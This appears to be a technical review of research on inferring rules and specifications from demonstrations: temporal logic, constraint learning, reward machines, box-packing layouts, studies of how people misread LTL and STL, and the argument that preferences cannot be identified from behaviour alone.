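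For rules that only require visits in any order, the learner can sometimes rely on spec-optimality and skip the search. Chou and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to visit three places around a building without hitting it. The objective combined distance with changes in the drone's rotation speed, and the learner didn't know the weights, the regions or the formula. After one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the places to visit, because the regions were unlabeled and a single flight didn't show which of the four boxes stood on the ground. With two or more demonstrations, the learner found the correct formula, and with four it also recovered the weights and all the regions exactly. The computation took 44 minutes.

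### Adding rules by hand

If obeying a rule takes no extra effort in the available environments, the person can state it instead. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), Innes and Ramamoorthy let an expert give a demonstration and then add LTL rules. They argue that some rules, such as not moving your hand above a certain speed near a fragile object, are easy to state but would take an enormous number of examples to convey. Some demonstrations are also clumsy. People who remotely controlled a robot to pour from a cup often tipped it too early.

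Their neural network produces a movement and receives two penalties, or losses. The imitation loss measures how far the movement is from the demonstration, and the rule loss measures how far it is from satisfying the added rule. The rule loss is roughly the largest violation at any moment for an "always" rule, and roughly the smallest for an "eventually" rule. A rule loss of zero means the movement satisfies the rule.

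Here are the average losses for four kinds of rule added to single demonstrations on a plane, and for two tasks on a real robot:

| Added rule | Rule loss without it | Rule loss with it | Imitation loss without it | Imitation loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0046 | 0.0127 |
| Visit two objects | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.0035 | 0.0228 |
| Stay within bounds | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
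| Stay below a speed | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| Robot: don't tip the cup early | 0.0833 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.0293 |
| Robot: avoid a bowl, visit a cube | 0.1143 | 0.0104 | 0.0059 | 0.0710 |

Innes and Ramamoorthy write that the rule loss almost disappeared in all four tasks on the plane, but it fell by only 8% for the speed limit, the kind of rule they had used to motivate the method. Training balances the rule against imitation, so the network can still partly break the rule. Watanabe and colleagues' method, by contrast, never trades off the safety rule against the demonstrations.

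To make the rules hold in new situations, the researchers also trained the network on slightly altered inputs, chosen to make it break the rule. This slightly lowered the loss on unseen inputs for most rules. For the rule about staying within bounds, the loss fell from 0.0022 to 0.0002.

A rule written by hand may also allow more than its author realises. Under the pouring rule, "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container", the robot held the cup steady for somewhat longer, as expected. But it also brought the cup close to the container earlier, after which the rule allowed tipping.

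### Learning what to avoid

A large related field tries to learn a single constraint, such as a zone that a robot must never enter, from safe demonstrations alone. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the same reasoning as the search for paths that take less effort. Its learner builds a model of how the robot moves, then simulates small random changes to the demonstrator's actions. It treats any change that would have earned a higher reward as evidence of a violation.

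They prove that if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the learner knows the robot's true motion and the value of every later situation, such a change must break the constraint at some step. The proof doesn't identify which step, so the method raises the average suspicion along the whole simulated run. The method also requires a known reward.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area the learner found overlapped the true one by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.425, although it also received data from runs that might have broken the constraint. For every method, the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden, so the test measured how well each method located the forbidden area but not whether it could determine the area's size.

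These simulated changes stay close to the demonstrations, so they reveal little about obstacles elsewhere. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead generates new demonstrations chosen to reveal more about the constraint. It builds on *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021), which combines the KKT conditions with a flexible statistical model, so the forbidden region doesn't have to be a box.

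More demonstrations may still not reveal what the person was trying to avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that this kind of learning recovers every state from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. Suppose drivers must not hit a wall, and their cars can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second they need 10 metres to stop, so safe drivers are never closer than 10 metres at that speed, and the learner concludes that being closer at that speed is forbidden.

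For these cars, the two rules permit the same safe driving, but they give different results for cars with stronger or weaker brakes. A car with brakes twice as strong can stop in 5 metres, so the learned rule would forbid some safe driving. A car with brakes half as strong needs 20 metres, so at 15 metres it could obey the learned rule and still be unable to stop in time.

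## Reward machines and how much behaviour must be observed

A few recorded runs show only part of how a demonstrator behaves. Suppose an observer instead knew the exact probability of every action in every place after every possible history. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) worked out how much of a multi-stage task this observer could recover and how long the histories would have to be.

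### Automata that pay rewards

A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task and outputs a reward, possibly zero, on each transition. For every state and every proposition, one function gives the next state and another gives the reward.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. The robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Its position alone doesn't determine the reward, because reaching the office without coffee earns nothing. A reward machine keeps track of whether the robot has coffee. Reaching the coffee machine moves the reward machine from *no coffee* to *has coffee*, and then reaching the office moves it to *done* and gives the reward of 1. Reaching the office in the *no coffee*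 state changes nothing.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for people who write a robot's rewards by hand. Learning methods usually treat the reward as a black box, but *Reward Machines* points out that the person who programmed the reward could show the robot how it is structured, and the robot would then need less practice.

A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for completing an acceptable run and 0 for everything else encodes a rule, like the automata for recharging and drying off. Other reward machines also encode how much the agent wants each outcome, so an observer has to infer that as well as the rule.

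### Two histories that end in the same cell

In the setting of Shehab and colleagues, the observer knows the environment, including what each action may lead to and which single proposition holds in each place. The observer also knows the agent's action probabilities after every history of propositions up to some length. Only the agent knows the rewards and the machine's current state.

The agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. This gives nearly the same formula as the causal-entropy model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia.

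The agent's choice depends only on where it is and on the machine's state. If the agent behaves differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led the machine to different states.

In the main example, a robot patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D on a four-by-four grid, where it sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The machine has four states, one for each room the robot must reach next. If the robot is in room A and has just started, it will tend to head for B, but if it has already visited B and then slipped back into A, it will tend to head for C. The histories A and ABA therefore lead to different machine states, even though the robot may be in the same cell after both.

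Even if the agent behaves the same way after two histories, the machine may be in a different state after each, because two states can produce the same behaviour.

Shehab and colleagues turn every pair of histories with different behaviour into a constraint for a logic solver:

1. The learner starts with a machine of one state.
2. For every pair of states and every proposition, the solver has a yes-or-no variable for whether that proposition leads from the first state to the second. Each state must have exactly one successor for each proposition.
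3. For each pair of histories with different behaviour, the solver requires the machine to end in different states.
4. If no machine of this size meets all the constraints, the learner allows one more state and tries again.
5. Once a machine fits, a standard method for inferring rewards finds payments that make the observed behaviour optimal.

For a patrol machine with four states, the solver has 64 variables, and there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, ways to connect the states. The preference for small machines is safe here, unlike with positive examples alone, because a one-state machine can't separate any histories, so a single pair of histories with different behaviour is enough to exclude it.

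The learner can also assume that repeating a proposition changes nothing, and treat AAABC as ABC. In the patrol example, this assumption cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to 0.8. But it excludes any task that depends on how long the agent stays somewhere, such as "stay in room A for two steps".

### How long the histories must be

Even a perfect observer can't always recover the exact machine, so Shehab and colleagues define when two machines count as the same. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if the best behaviour for each gives every action the same probability after every possible history. Machines that always give the same rewards are policy-equivalent, but so are some that give different rewards.

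Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner returns a machine policy-equivalent to the true one if it is given the action probabilities after every history of up to |S| × *u*² propositions. Here |S| is the number of places in the environment, and *u* is an upper bound on the number of states in the true machine.

The proof works by shortening histories. If the learned machine fits every pair of histories up to this length but fails on some longer pair, then the agent behaves differently after the two histories, yet the learned machine ends in the same state after both. When the true and learned machines run side by side as the agent moves, each moment combines the agent's place, a state of the true machine and a state of the learned one. There are at most |S| × *u* × *u* such combinations.

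A history longer than the limit must reach some combination twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a shorter history that is still possible and ends in the same combination. Repeating this brings both histories within the limit. The true machine still ends in the same two states, so the agent's behaviour still differs, and the learned machine still doesn't separate the two histories. But the learner required the learned machine to separate every such pair within the limit, so the longer pair can't exist.

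For the patrol, the theorem gives a length of 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of up to six propositions were enough. After each solution, the researchers added a constraint that excluded it and ran the solver again, until no solutions were left. They found six machines, each the true machine with its states renamed. There are six because the start state is fixed and the names of the other three can be arranged in six ways.

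The sufficient length depends on the environment as well as the task. When the researchers put a hallway between the rooms, the robot needed the history AHBHC to reach the stage that ABC had reached before, and they used histories of up to nine propositions. They also tested two tasks with three coloured blocks on three piles, which can form 60 configurations:

| Task | Places or configurations | Machine states allowed | Length in the theorem | Length used | Machines that fit |
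|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | Only renamings |
| Build configurations a, b and c in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings |
| Build a, then b, but never d | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 |

Stopping early, as in the patrol, is safe only if the limit on the number of machine states is right. For the first nine rounds, a guard who skips room C on every tenth round would move almost exactly like one who never skips it. The full machine for this guard needs about 40 states, and with that limit the theorem gives a length of 25,600. An observer rarely has a firm limit on how much of the past a real person keeps track of.

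### When success and failure look the same

The last task in the table shows that even exact probabilities can leave out information about the true machine. If the robot builds configuration a and then b, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden configuration d, it earns 0.2 once and nothing after that. The true machine has separate states for these two outcomes.

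In both states, the robot's actions can no longer change its rewards, so it chooses them completely at random. It therefore behaves the same way after a success as after a failure, and the two states cannot be told apart from any pair of histories, however long.

More than 1,000 machines fit when four states are allowed. When only three are allowed, one machine fits, not counting renamed copies, and it merges success and failure into a single final state. The learner is biased towards small machines, so it would return this one.

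The merged machine can still give different rewards on entry. At the researchers' discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A machine that gives a single reward of 10 for reaching b or 0.2 for reaching d, and nothing afterwards, therefore gives the robot the same incentives as the unmerged machine. This is good enough for a robot that only has to repeat the task.

The merged machine can't show whether a finished run was acceptable, because its final state no longer records this. It would also be the wrong starting point for a longer task. If the robot had to deliver the blocks after a success and call for help after a failure, it would need to know which had happened. The observer could learn the difference with a single membership query, by asking the person whether building a, then d, then b is acceptable.

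### From exact probabilities to recorded runs

An observer normally has to estimate action probabilities from demonstrations. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the method to demonstrations from an optimal policy. The learner counts which actions the agent took in each place after each history, and adds a constraint only when the counts differ enough.

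This can take a lot of data. Suppose that, at the same place, an agent goes left 30% of the time after one history and 20% after another. A standard statistical test at the 5% level needs about 300 visits to that place after each history to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Shehab and colleagues simulated demonstrations of the two block tasks, each 20 steps long, and counted the machines that still fit:

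| Demonstrations | Machines that fit: a, b and c in order | Machines that fit: forbidden configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

Each machine appears twice in these counts because two of its states can swap names. A count of four therefore means that the true machine and one wrong machine remain.

In the first task, the wrong machine differs from the true one in a single transition. If the robot has built a and b and then happens to rebuild a, the next step in the true machine is still c, while the wrong machine goes back a stage. Neither 5,000 nor 100,000 demonstrations were enough to distinguish the two machines, but a million were.

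In the second task, a million demonstrations were not enough to rule out one wrong machine. If the robot passes through the forbidden configuration after the first stage, this machine stays in the same state, and the robot can still finish the task. To exclude the machine, the learner would have to compare two visits to the first configuration, one of them after the forbidden configuration. Such histories are possible within 20 steps, but the robot moves at random once it has passed through the forbidden configuration, so it seldom returns to the first configuration by the right route.

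Exact probabilities would have revealed the difference. The prohibition was hard to learn from samples because the evidence for it was in what the robot does after breaking it. A careful person might never break it. Their avoidance could still affect the inferred rewards, but no recorded history would show which state the machine enters after a violation.

For larger environments, the length in the theorem is impractically long. The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm with two joints that had to visit three poses. They divided its angles and speeds into about 17.4 million combinations. With three machine states, the theorem gives a history length of roughly 157 million steps, while each run of the arm lasted 160. As with the patrol, the bound guarantees that some finite length is enough, but it is little help in estimating how much data a particular task requires.

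### Learning the propositions as well

So far the observer has known which cells belong to which room. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption. The solver receives histories of cells and must assign a proposition to each cell while it builds the machine. The theorem still holds, with the same length.

The learner groups cells by their effect on the task. On the patrol grid, it recovered the rooms and the machine exactly from histories of up to nine cells. It found 36 solutions that differ only in their labels, because there are six ways to label the machine's states and six ways to label the rooms. It also succeeded when the rooms had irregular shapes.

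Swapping the names of the machine's states is harmless, but unnamed propositions are a problem in a new environment. Suppose the learner groups four cells together because the robot avoids them. The robot would behave the same way whether the cells were wet, dark or close to a fragile shelf. In another building, the learner couldn't tell which cells to avoid, because it would have only a list of cells from the first building.

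*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) presents an earlier method that also works without given propositions. The method identifies key events directly from visual demonstrations of a robot handling objects, and the paper reports that a robot could learn the best behaviour from the resulting machine. Events a camera can recognise might carry over to a new room more easily than a list of cells.

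### Choosing which histories to compare

The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. For the patrol with unknown rooms, histories of up to nine cells gave 414 million pairs with different behaviour, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The solver received only a random sample of them. Most of the 414 million pairs are redundant, so the 2026 method looks for the useful ones.

The learner starts with all the pairs up to a short length and collects machines that fit them. It then searches for two slightly longer histories that end in the same cell but that only some of the candidates, ideally half, put in the same state. The learner looks up how the agent behaves after each history. If the behaviour differs, every candidate that put the two histories in the same state is wrong, so one comparison can eliminate half of the candidates. The learner then adds the constraint and repeats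 the search with longer histories.

Roy and Huang's learner also looks for cases on which its candidates disagree, and either answer rules out at least one of them. With reward machines, however, identical behaviour doesn't rule out any candidates, because two different states can produce it.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with at most 250 comparisons at each length:

- **Pick up and drop off.** A robot had to go back and forth between two corners of a warehouse while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. Histories of up to three cells left more than 150,000 candidates, of which the researchers kept 10,000. When the learner used 100 candidates at a time to choose its comparisons, all 15 trials were left with only renamings of the true machine by length 12. Randomly chosen comparisons had eliminated nothing useful even by length 20.
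- **Patrol.** Histories of up to six cells left 1,152 candidates. Using 200 at a time, the learner reached the 36 correct solutions by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Random comparisons left an average of 378 candidates.

In the patrol, the selective method stored 0.29 million pairs instead of 414 million and took about an hour instead of two. Solving the initial problem with histories of up to six cells took most of that hour.

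These reductions are in computation. The comparisons themselves required no observation of behaviour, because the learner could look up a simulated expert's exact probabilities. A person's probabilities would have to be estimated from repeated runs. The patrol test allowed up to 1,750 comparisons, each involving two histories. If each history needed 300 visits for a reliable estimate, the person would have to complete up to about a million runs. An observer could instead ask people what they would do after a given history, but a single answer would give one action, not its probability.

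### Applying the method to living demonstrators

In the journal version, Shehab and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of mice in a maze. The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021), in which thirsty mice explored a branching maze with water at one end. A mouse made about 2,000 decisions per hour, or about 16 for each of the maze's 127 places if spread evenly, before the observer separates them by history.

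Most combinations of place and machine state never occurred in the data, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. But the model gives every action a positive probability, so Shehab and colleagues raised all the low values to 0.05 before inferring the rewards. The inferred rewards therefore depend partly on their choice of 0.05.

The mice also learned during the experiment, and many improved abruptly from one minute to the next, but the method assumes a single fixed policy. If a mouse behaves differently at a junction because it has since found the water, the observer may mistake the change for a move to another stage of the task.

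History can also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to the task. Rosenberg and colleagues found that local turning rules largely explained how the mice searched the maze, without assuming any overall memory of the places they had visited. Such a rule can make a mouse's next turn depend on the direction it came from. The solver has to separate histories that differ in this direction, so it may add machine states that reflect only how the mouse moves around.

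In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may need memory: it may be uncertain about its surroundings, or the task may have several stages. Their method is meant to recover the memory needed to track the task's stages. Suppose someone looks for their keys in the kitchen, doesn't find them and goes upstairs. At the foot of the stairs, they behave differently before and after visiting the kitchen because they have learned that the keys aren't there. A learner that attributes all memory to the task would wrongly conclude that visiting the kitchen is a required stage.

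The argument about pairs of histories doesn't require the person to be good at the task. Someone who often goes the wrong way still reveals the stages, as long as their choices depend only on where they are and which stage they have reached. Optimality matters for the last step, when the learner infers the rewards. The usual ambiguity of reward functions then adds to any ambiguity about the machine.

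The event labels matter more. Parac and colleagues point out that sensors and AI models rarely detect events perfectly, and that mistakes lead to incorrect reward machines. If a camera misses a person picking up coffee, the recorded history will look the same as one in which they didn't, even though the person will behave differently afterwards. Parac et al.'s method, Prob-IRM, gives more weight to histories recorded with high confidence. In their tests, robots that used it did about as well as robots with handwritten reward machines. But Prob-IRM learns from the robot's own attempts, and the robot finds out after each one whether it reached the goal. An observer who only watches a person doesn't get that information.

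## Packing a box by rules that people show, say or write down

People, unlike mice, can describe their task, so researchers can compare the rules people show with the rules they state. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) makes this comparison for packing a box. Participants arranged coloured objects, described the pattern in words and then wrote it as a formula. The dinner-table study, which Julie Shah also worked on, was largely about the order in which people place things. The box study concerns only where things end up, so it uses a finished layout instead of a trace.

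### A language for layouts

The rule language, PARCC (positionally-augmented region connection calculus), represents every object as a rectangle on a flat surface, with sides running north–south and east–west. Each object belongs to a class, such as "blue" or "wall".

There are two basic relations between classes, each with a direction. DR ("discrete from") compares positions, so DR_N(blue, red) means that every blue object lies north of every red one. EC ("externally connected") describes contact, so EC_W(blue, wall) means that every blue object touches at least one wall on its west side.

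A clause joins such relations with "or", and a full rule joins clauses with "and". "Every blue object touches another blue object" is a clause with four relations, one for each side. Taken literally, the paper's definition of "or" makes this clause impossible to satisfy, because all the blue objects would need a blue neighbour on the same side. The northernmost one has none to its north, the easternmost has none to its east, and so on. The learner instead checks the clause separately for each object, so one object may have its neighbour to the east and another to the south, as the researchers intended.

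"Not" also has an unusual meaning. "Not DR_N(blue, wall)" means that no blue object lies north of all the walls. If one blue object lies north of the box and another lies inside it, both DR_N(blue, wall) and its negation are false. This definition gives a short way to require that the blue objects are inside the box, by stating that none of them lies north, south, east or west of all four walls.

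### Which clauses the learner keeps

The learner receives several layouts made by one person and treats them all as following that person's rule. It first finds every clause, up to a fixed length, that all the layouts satisfy, skipping any that a shorter clause already implies. To limit the search, the researchers allowed only clauses whose relations start with the same class and are either all about direction or all about contact.

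Some of these clauses will hold by coincidence, so the learner applies a chance test much like Daikon's. It makes 100 random layouts by copying the person's layouts and moving every object to a random position. It calculates the fraction *q* of the relevant objects in these random layouts that satisfy the clause. If the person's layouts contain *m* relevant objects, the learner estimates the chance that all of them would satisfy the clause by coincidence as *q*^*m*, and keeps the clause if this is below 5%.

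Suppose a clause is about blue objects, and the person made eight layouts with three blue objects in each. If 85% of randomly placed objects satisfy the clause, the chance that 24 randomly placed objects would all satisfy it is 0.85^24, or about 2%, and the learner keeps the clause. If 90% satisfy it, the chance is about 8% and the learner drops it. The result also depends on how many objects the person had to place. With only two blue objects per layout, the chance for the first clause would be 0.85^16, or about 7%, so the learner would drop it even if the person had followed it equally carefully.

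Multiplying the fractions assumes that objects satisfy a clause independently of each other. Cuellar and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic, but it keeps the calculation manageable. For example, in random layouts with three objects of each colour, a red object lies north of all three blue ones a quarter of the time, ignoring the objects' sizes. So 75% of red objects satisfy the clause "no red object lies north of all the blue ones", and the learner estimates the probability that 24 red objects all satisfy it as 0.1%.

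But the three red objects in a layout are compared with the same blue ones, so they tend to pass or fail together. The layout satisfies the clause whenever the northernmost of its six objects is blue, which happens half the time. The chance that all eight layouts satisfy it is therefore 0.4%, about four times the estimate. This clause passes the test either way, but a similar error could let through a clause whose true chance is slightly above the 5% limit.

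The learner checked about 49,000 clauses per participant, and Cuellar and colleagues did not correct for testing so many. If 1,000 unintended clauses each had a 3% chance of holding in all eight layouts, the learner would keep about 30 of them. The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to about one in a million. With 24 objects, the learner would then keep a clause only if at most 56% of randomly placed objects satisfied it. That could remove "no blue object lies north of the box", a rule that most people packing a box would insist on, because a random position on the table may well not be north of the box.

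The learner seems to have accepted few clauses by chance alone. When the researchers also allowed clauses that start with different classes, it checked about 470,000 of them per participant but inferred exactly the same rules as before for everyone. This result doesn't rule out regularities that people produce without meaning to, because those aren't random.

### Eight layouts, a description and a formula

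The 35 participants, aged 18 to 34, worked on a screen that showed a table with an open box on it. For each layout, they had to place two to four objects of each of three colours. They first made five layouts however they liked. The researchers then showed them eight example layouts, built to satisfy 12 rules, and asked them to make eight more that followed all the patterns they had noticed. Next, the participants described the patterns in words. The researchers introduced PARCC only after this, and then asked the participants to write a formal rule for their own layouts.

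The 12 rules were of four kinds, with three of each. The table gives the percentage of participants for whom each kind appeared:

| Kind of rule | Inferred from layouts | Described in words | Written in PARCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is north of red, green is east of red, green is east of blue | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object sits in a corner formed by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
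| Each object is inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

The gap between words and formulas is the easier one to interpret. For each colour, 29 people described the rule about touching in words, but only seven wrote it in PARCC. Most of them evidently knew the rule but had trouble with the notation, which was new to them and needs four relations joined by "or" to express this rule.

The difference between people's layouts and their words is harder to explain. Only one person in 35 mentioned that the objects were inside the box, although the learner inferred this for at least 26 people in each colour.

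Cuellar and colleagues take this as evidence that people leave out part of what they intend. That is plausible for the box. Someone asked about the patterns in a packed box may find it too obvious to mention that the items go inside, though they could easily say so if asked where the items belong. A robot that relied on the description might then arrange the items in those patterns beside the box.

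But the learner may also infer rules that people satisfied only as a side effect of copying the examples. The examples satisfied all 12 rules, so anyone who reproduced them closely would satisfy the rules too, whatever they intended. Suppose a participant packed the blue objects tightly into the north-west corner. Each blue object could then have a wall or another blue object to its west, and something touching it to the north or south. The learner would infer the corner rule, although the participant may never have thought about what each object touches.

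The descriptions don't fully specify the rules. Several participants wrote that objects of one colour "cluster" around a corner, but some of them always put the objects against the walls, while others only put them nearby. The layouts are therefore more detailed than the word "cluster", but a person who always put objects against the walls might still have accepted a small gap.

The researchers could have used a membership query here, showing each participant a layout that matched their description but had a gap between two blue objects or left a blue object outside the box, and asking whether it was acceptable. A "no" would be good evidence that the person cared about the rule the layout broke.

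The percentages also cover only the 12 rules that the researchers built into the examples. Cuellar and colleagues don't report how many other rules the learner inferred. A learner that skipped the chance test and kept every clause would have done at least as well in the first column, but it would have attributed many more rules to each person.

### What the ratings can decide

At the end, a program generated two layouts for each participant. One fitted the inferred rules as well as possible, and the other fitted the formal rule the participant had written. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each matched the patterns in their own layouts. Layouts based on the inferred rules scored significantly above the neutral 3, and those based on the written rules scored significantly below it.

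This shows that the inferred rules captured much of what participants could see in their own layouts, and that the participants' formulas missed a lot of it. It doesn't show that participants intended the inferred rules, because the question was about resemblance. A rule that the learner extracts from someone's layouts makes a generated layout look more like theirs, so it could raise the rating even if the person didn't mean to follow it.

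The ratings also don't compare demonstrations with plain words, since the program generated no layout from the descriptions. That comparison comes from the percentages in the table, which required the researchers to decide which formulas each description expressed. They acknowledge that this was subjective.

For 15 of the participants, the learner used a stricter chance test, which replaced the random layouts with 100 that the other 20 participants had made before they saw any examples. This could filter out rules that only reflect ordinary tidiness. For example, if 95% of the objects in those layouts were inside the box, the chance that another 24 would all be inside is 29%, so the learner would drop the rule about the box. The dropped rule could be a habit, or it could be a requirement so obvious that everyone meets it without being told.

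The two groups gave similar ratings, and Cuellar and colleagues conclude that random layouts are a reasonable substitute for human ones. But the learner could have inferred different rules for the two groups despite the similar ratings. The published percentages combine the groups, so a reader can't tell whether comparing with human layouts removed any rules.

### Misreading temporal logic

A person could also check the inferred rule before a robot uses it, but they would have to understand the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand LTL. The project began after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL. Nobody in the audience noticed, although the audience knew something about LTL.

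First, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions and answered each other's. The most revealing questions then went to two later groups of students and to 29 researchers who had used LTL. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether traces satisfied a formula.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later put similar questions to people at a research symposium on temporal logic over finite traces. These are the error rates from both studies:

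| Group | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 24 respondents from the symposium and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |

Error rates on everyday formulas are probably lower, because the researchers chose questions that tend to expose misunderstandings. But the symposium group, which included world-class specialists, got a third of its formulas wrong.

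The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Someone who means "the red light is always on" may write a formula that requires it only at the first moment. When reading formulas, people more often made the opposite mistake and added an operator that wasn't there. This can lead them to approve a learner's wrong formula. For example, Fahim and colleagues' learner returned "not p" when the true rule was "never p", and a reader who mentally adds "always" would accept it.

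Many people also misunderstood "until" in LTL. "Red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud described such formulas as if green might never come on. Some people wrote "(always red) until not red". A trace can satisfy this only if red is off at the first moment, because red can't be on forever and later go off.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built an online tutor to correct such errors and found similar ones in its records (*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, 2025). By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% wrong. Confusion over a missing "always" was again the most common error, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor gives people more questions on whatever they find hard, so their answers aren't a fair sample either.

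### Checking everything a rule allows

To approve a formula, a person has to know what it means and also work out whether it permits anything they would reject. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, which resembles LTL but describes numerical signals and attaches time windows to its operators, as in "always between seconds 5 and 10". Ho Chit Siu also worked on the later box study.

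The 62 participants included people from the general public and some with training in formal methods. Each saw 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag, each with a starting map and a rule that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. They had to decide whether every plan the rule allowed would win. If not, they had to say whether the rule allowed some losing plan or no plan at all.

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but someone who always answered "valid" could expect to get 50%, because the rule guaranteed a win in half of the cases.

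Participants usually answered "valid" whether a rule guaranteed a win or allowed a loss, so they were usually wrong about the second kind. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Accepting a faulty rule is the more dangerous error for rule inference, because positive examples can't show that a learned rule is too broad, and these results suggest that a human reviewer may often miss it too.

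Presenting the rule as indented English or a decision tree instead of a formula made no detectable difference, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The researchers also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. None of them had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

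Participants in the box study never had to read their inferred rules. Those rules have no time windows, so they might be easier to check than the game's rules. But a person would still have to imagine every layout a rule allows, and the layout participants rated was only one of these.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

People do better when they only have to judge single traces. At the symposium, respondents made mistakes in 8% of these judgments, compared with 20% when they described formulas.

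Prasad, Austen and colleagues' *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* presents PICK, a tool built around this strength. The user describes a rule in words, and a language model proposes several formal versions. PICK then finds examples on which the versions disagree and asks the user to accept or reject them. It drops a version once two of the user's verdicts contradict it. In tests, people answered PICK's questions, whereas a program answered the similar questions from Roy and Huang's learner.

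For the test with LTL, the researchers used three requirements from the earlier studies of misconceptions, such as "red is on in exactly one state". The candidates were formulas that trained people had written in those studies, and many were wrong. Fifty online participants, who needed no knowledge of LTL, judged traces without seeing any formulas. They arrived at the right formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56%). Trained people in the two earlier studies had written a correct formula 43% and 44% of the time.

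The comparison favours PICK because the right formula was always among the candidates, while the trained people had to produce it themselves. Most of PICK's advantage also came from one of the three requirements. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report in *Eventually, Understanding* that PICK took a median of 13 judgments with nine candidates, 10 with seven and 8 with three.

A test with regular expressions was fairer, since everyone had the same four candidates. One rule was that words contain only the letters *a* and *b*, have at least two letters, and have a *b* in every even position. Of the 50 people who chose by reading the expressions, 22% picked the right one. Of those who judged example words, 60% found it if they could also see the expressions and 72% if they couldn't. The difference between 60% and 72% could easily be due to chance.

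In another problem, about calendar dates, all four candidates were wrong. Only 26% of the readers recognised this, while about two thirds of the people who judged examples ended up rejecting all four. For the other two problems, judging examples helped less or made no clear difference. Thirteen readers said they regularly used regular expressions, but none of them solved both the date problem and the one about *a* and *b*.

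People still make mistakes when they judge examples. In early trials, PICK dropped a candidate rule after one verdict against it, and many participants eliminated every candidate, including the right one if it was on the list. Requiring two verdicts against a candidate made this less common. But when a person rejects every candidate, the verdicts don't show whether the person made mistakes or wants a rule that isn't on the list.

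## Telling a rule from a mistake or a habit

Behaviour, like a string of rejected candidate rules, can mean that the person wants something unusual or that they have made mistakes. Someone who always walks the long way round a wet floor may have a rule against crossing it, may wrongly believe that their route is shorter, or may take it out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can settle such questions unless the observer assumes something about how people choose.

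### Three explanations of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the environment and the exact policy, and so has nothing left to learn from watching.

Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. An assistant who wants to help the person therefore has no safe choice. Whatever the assistant does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

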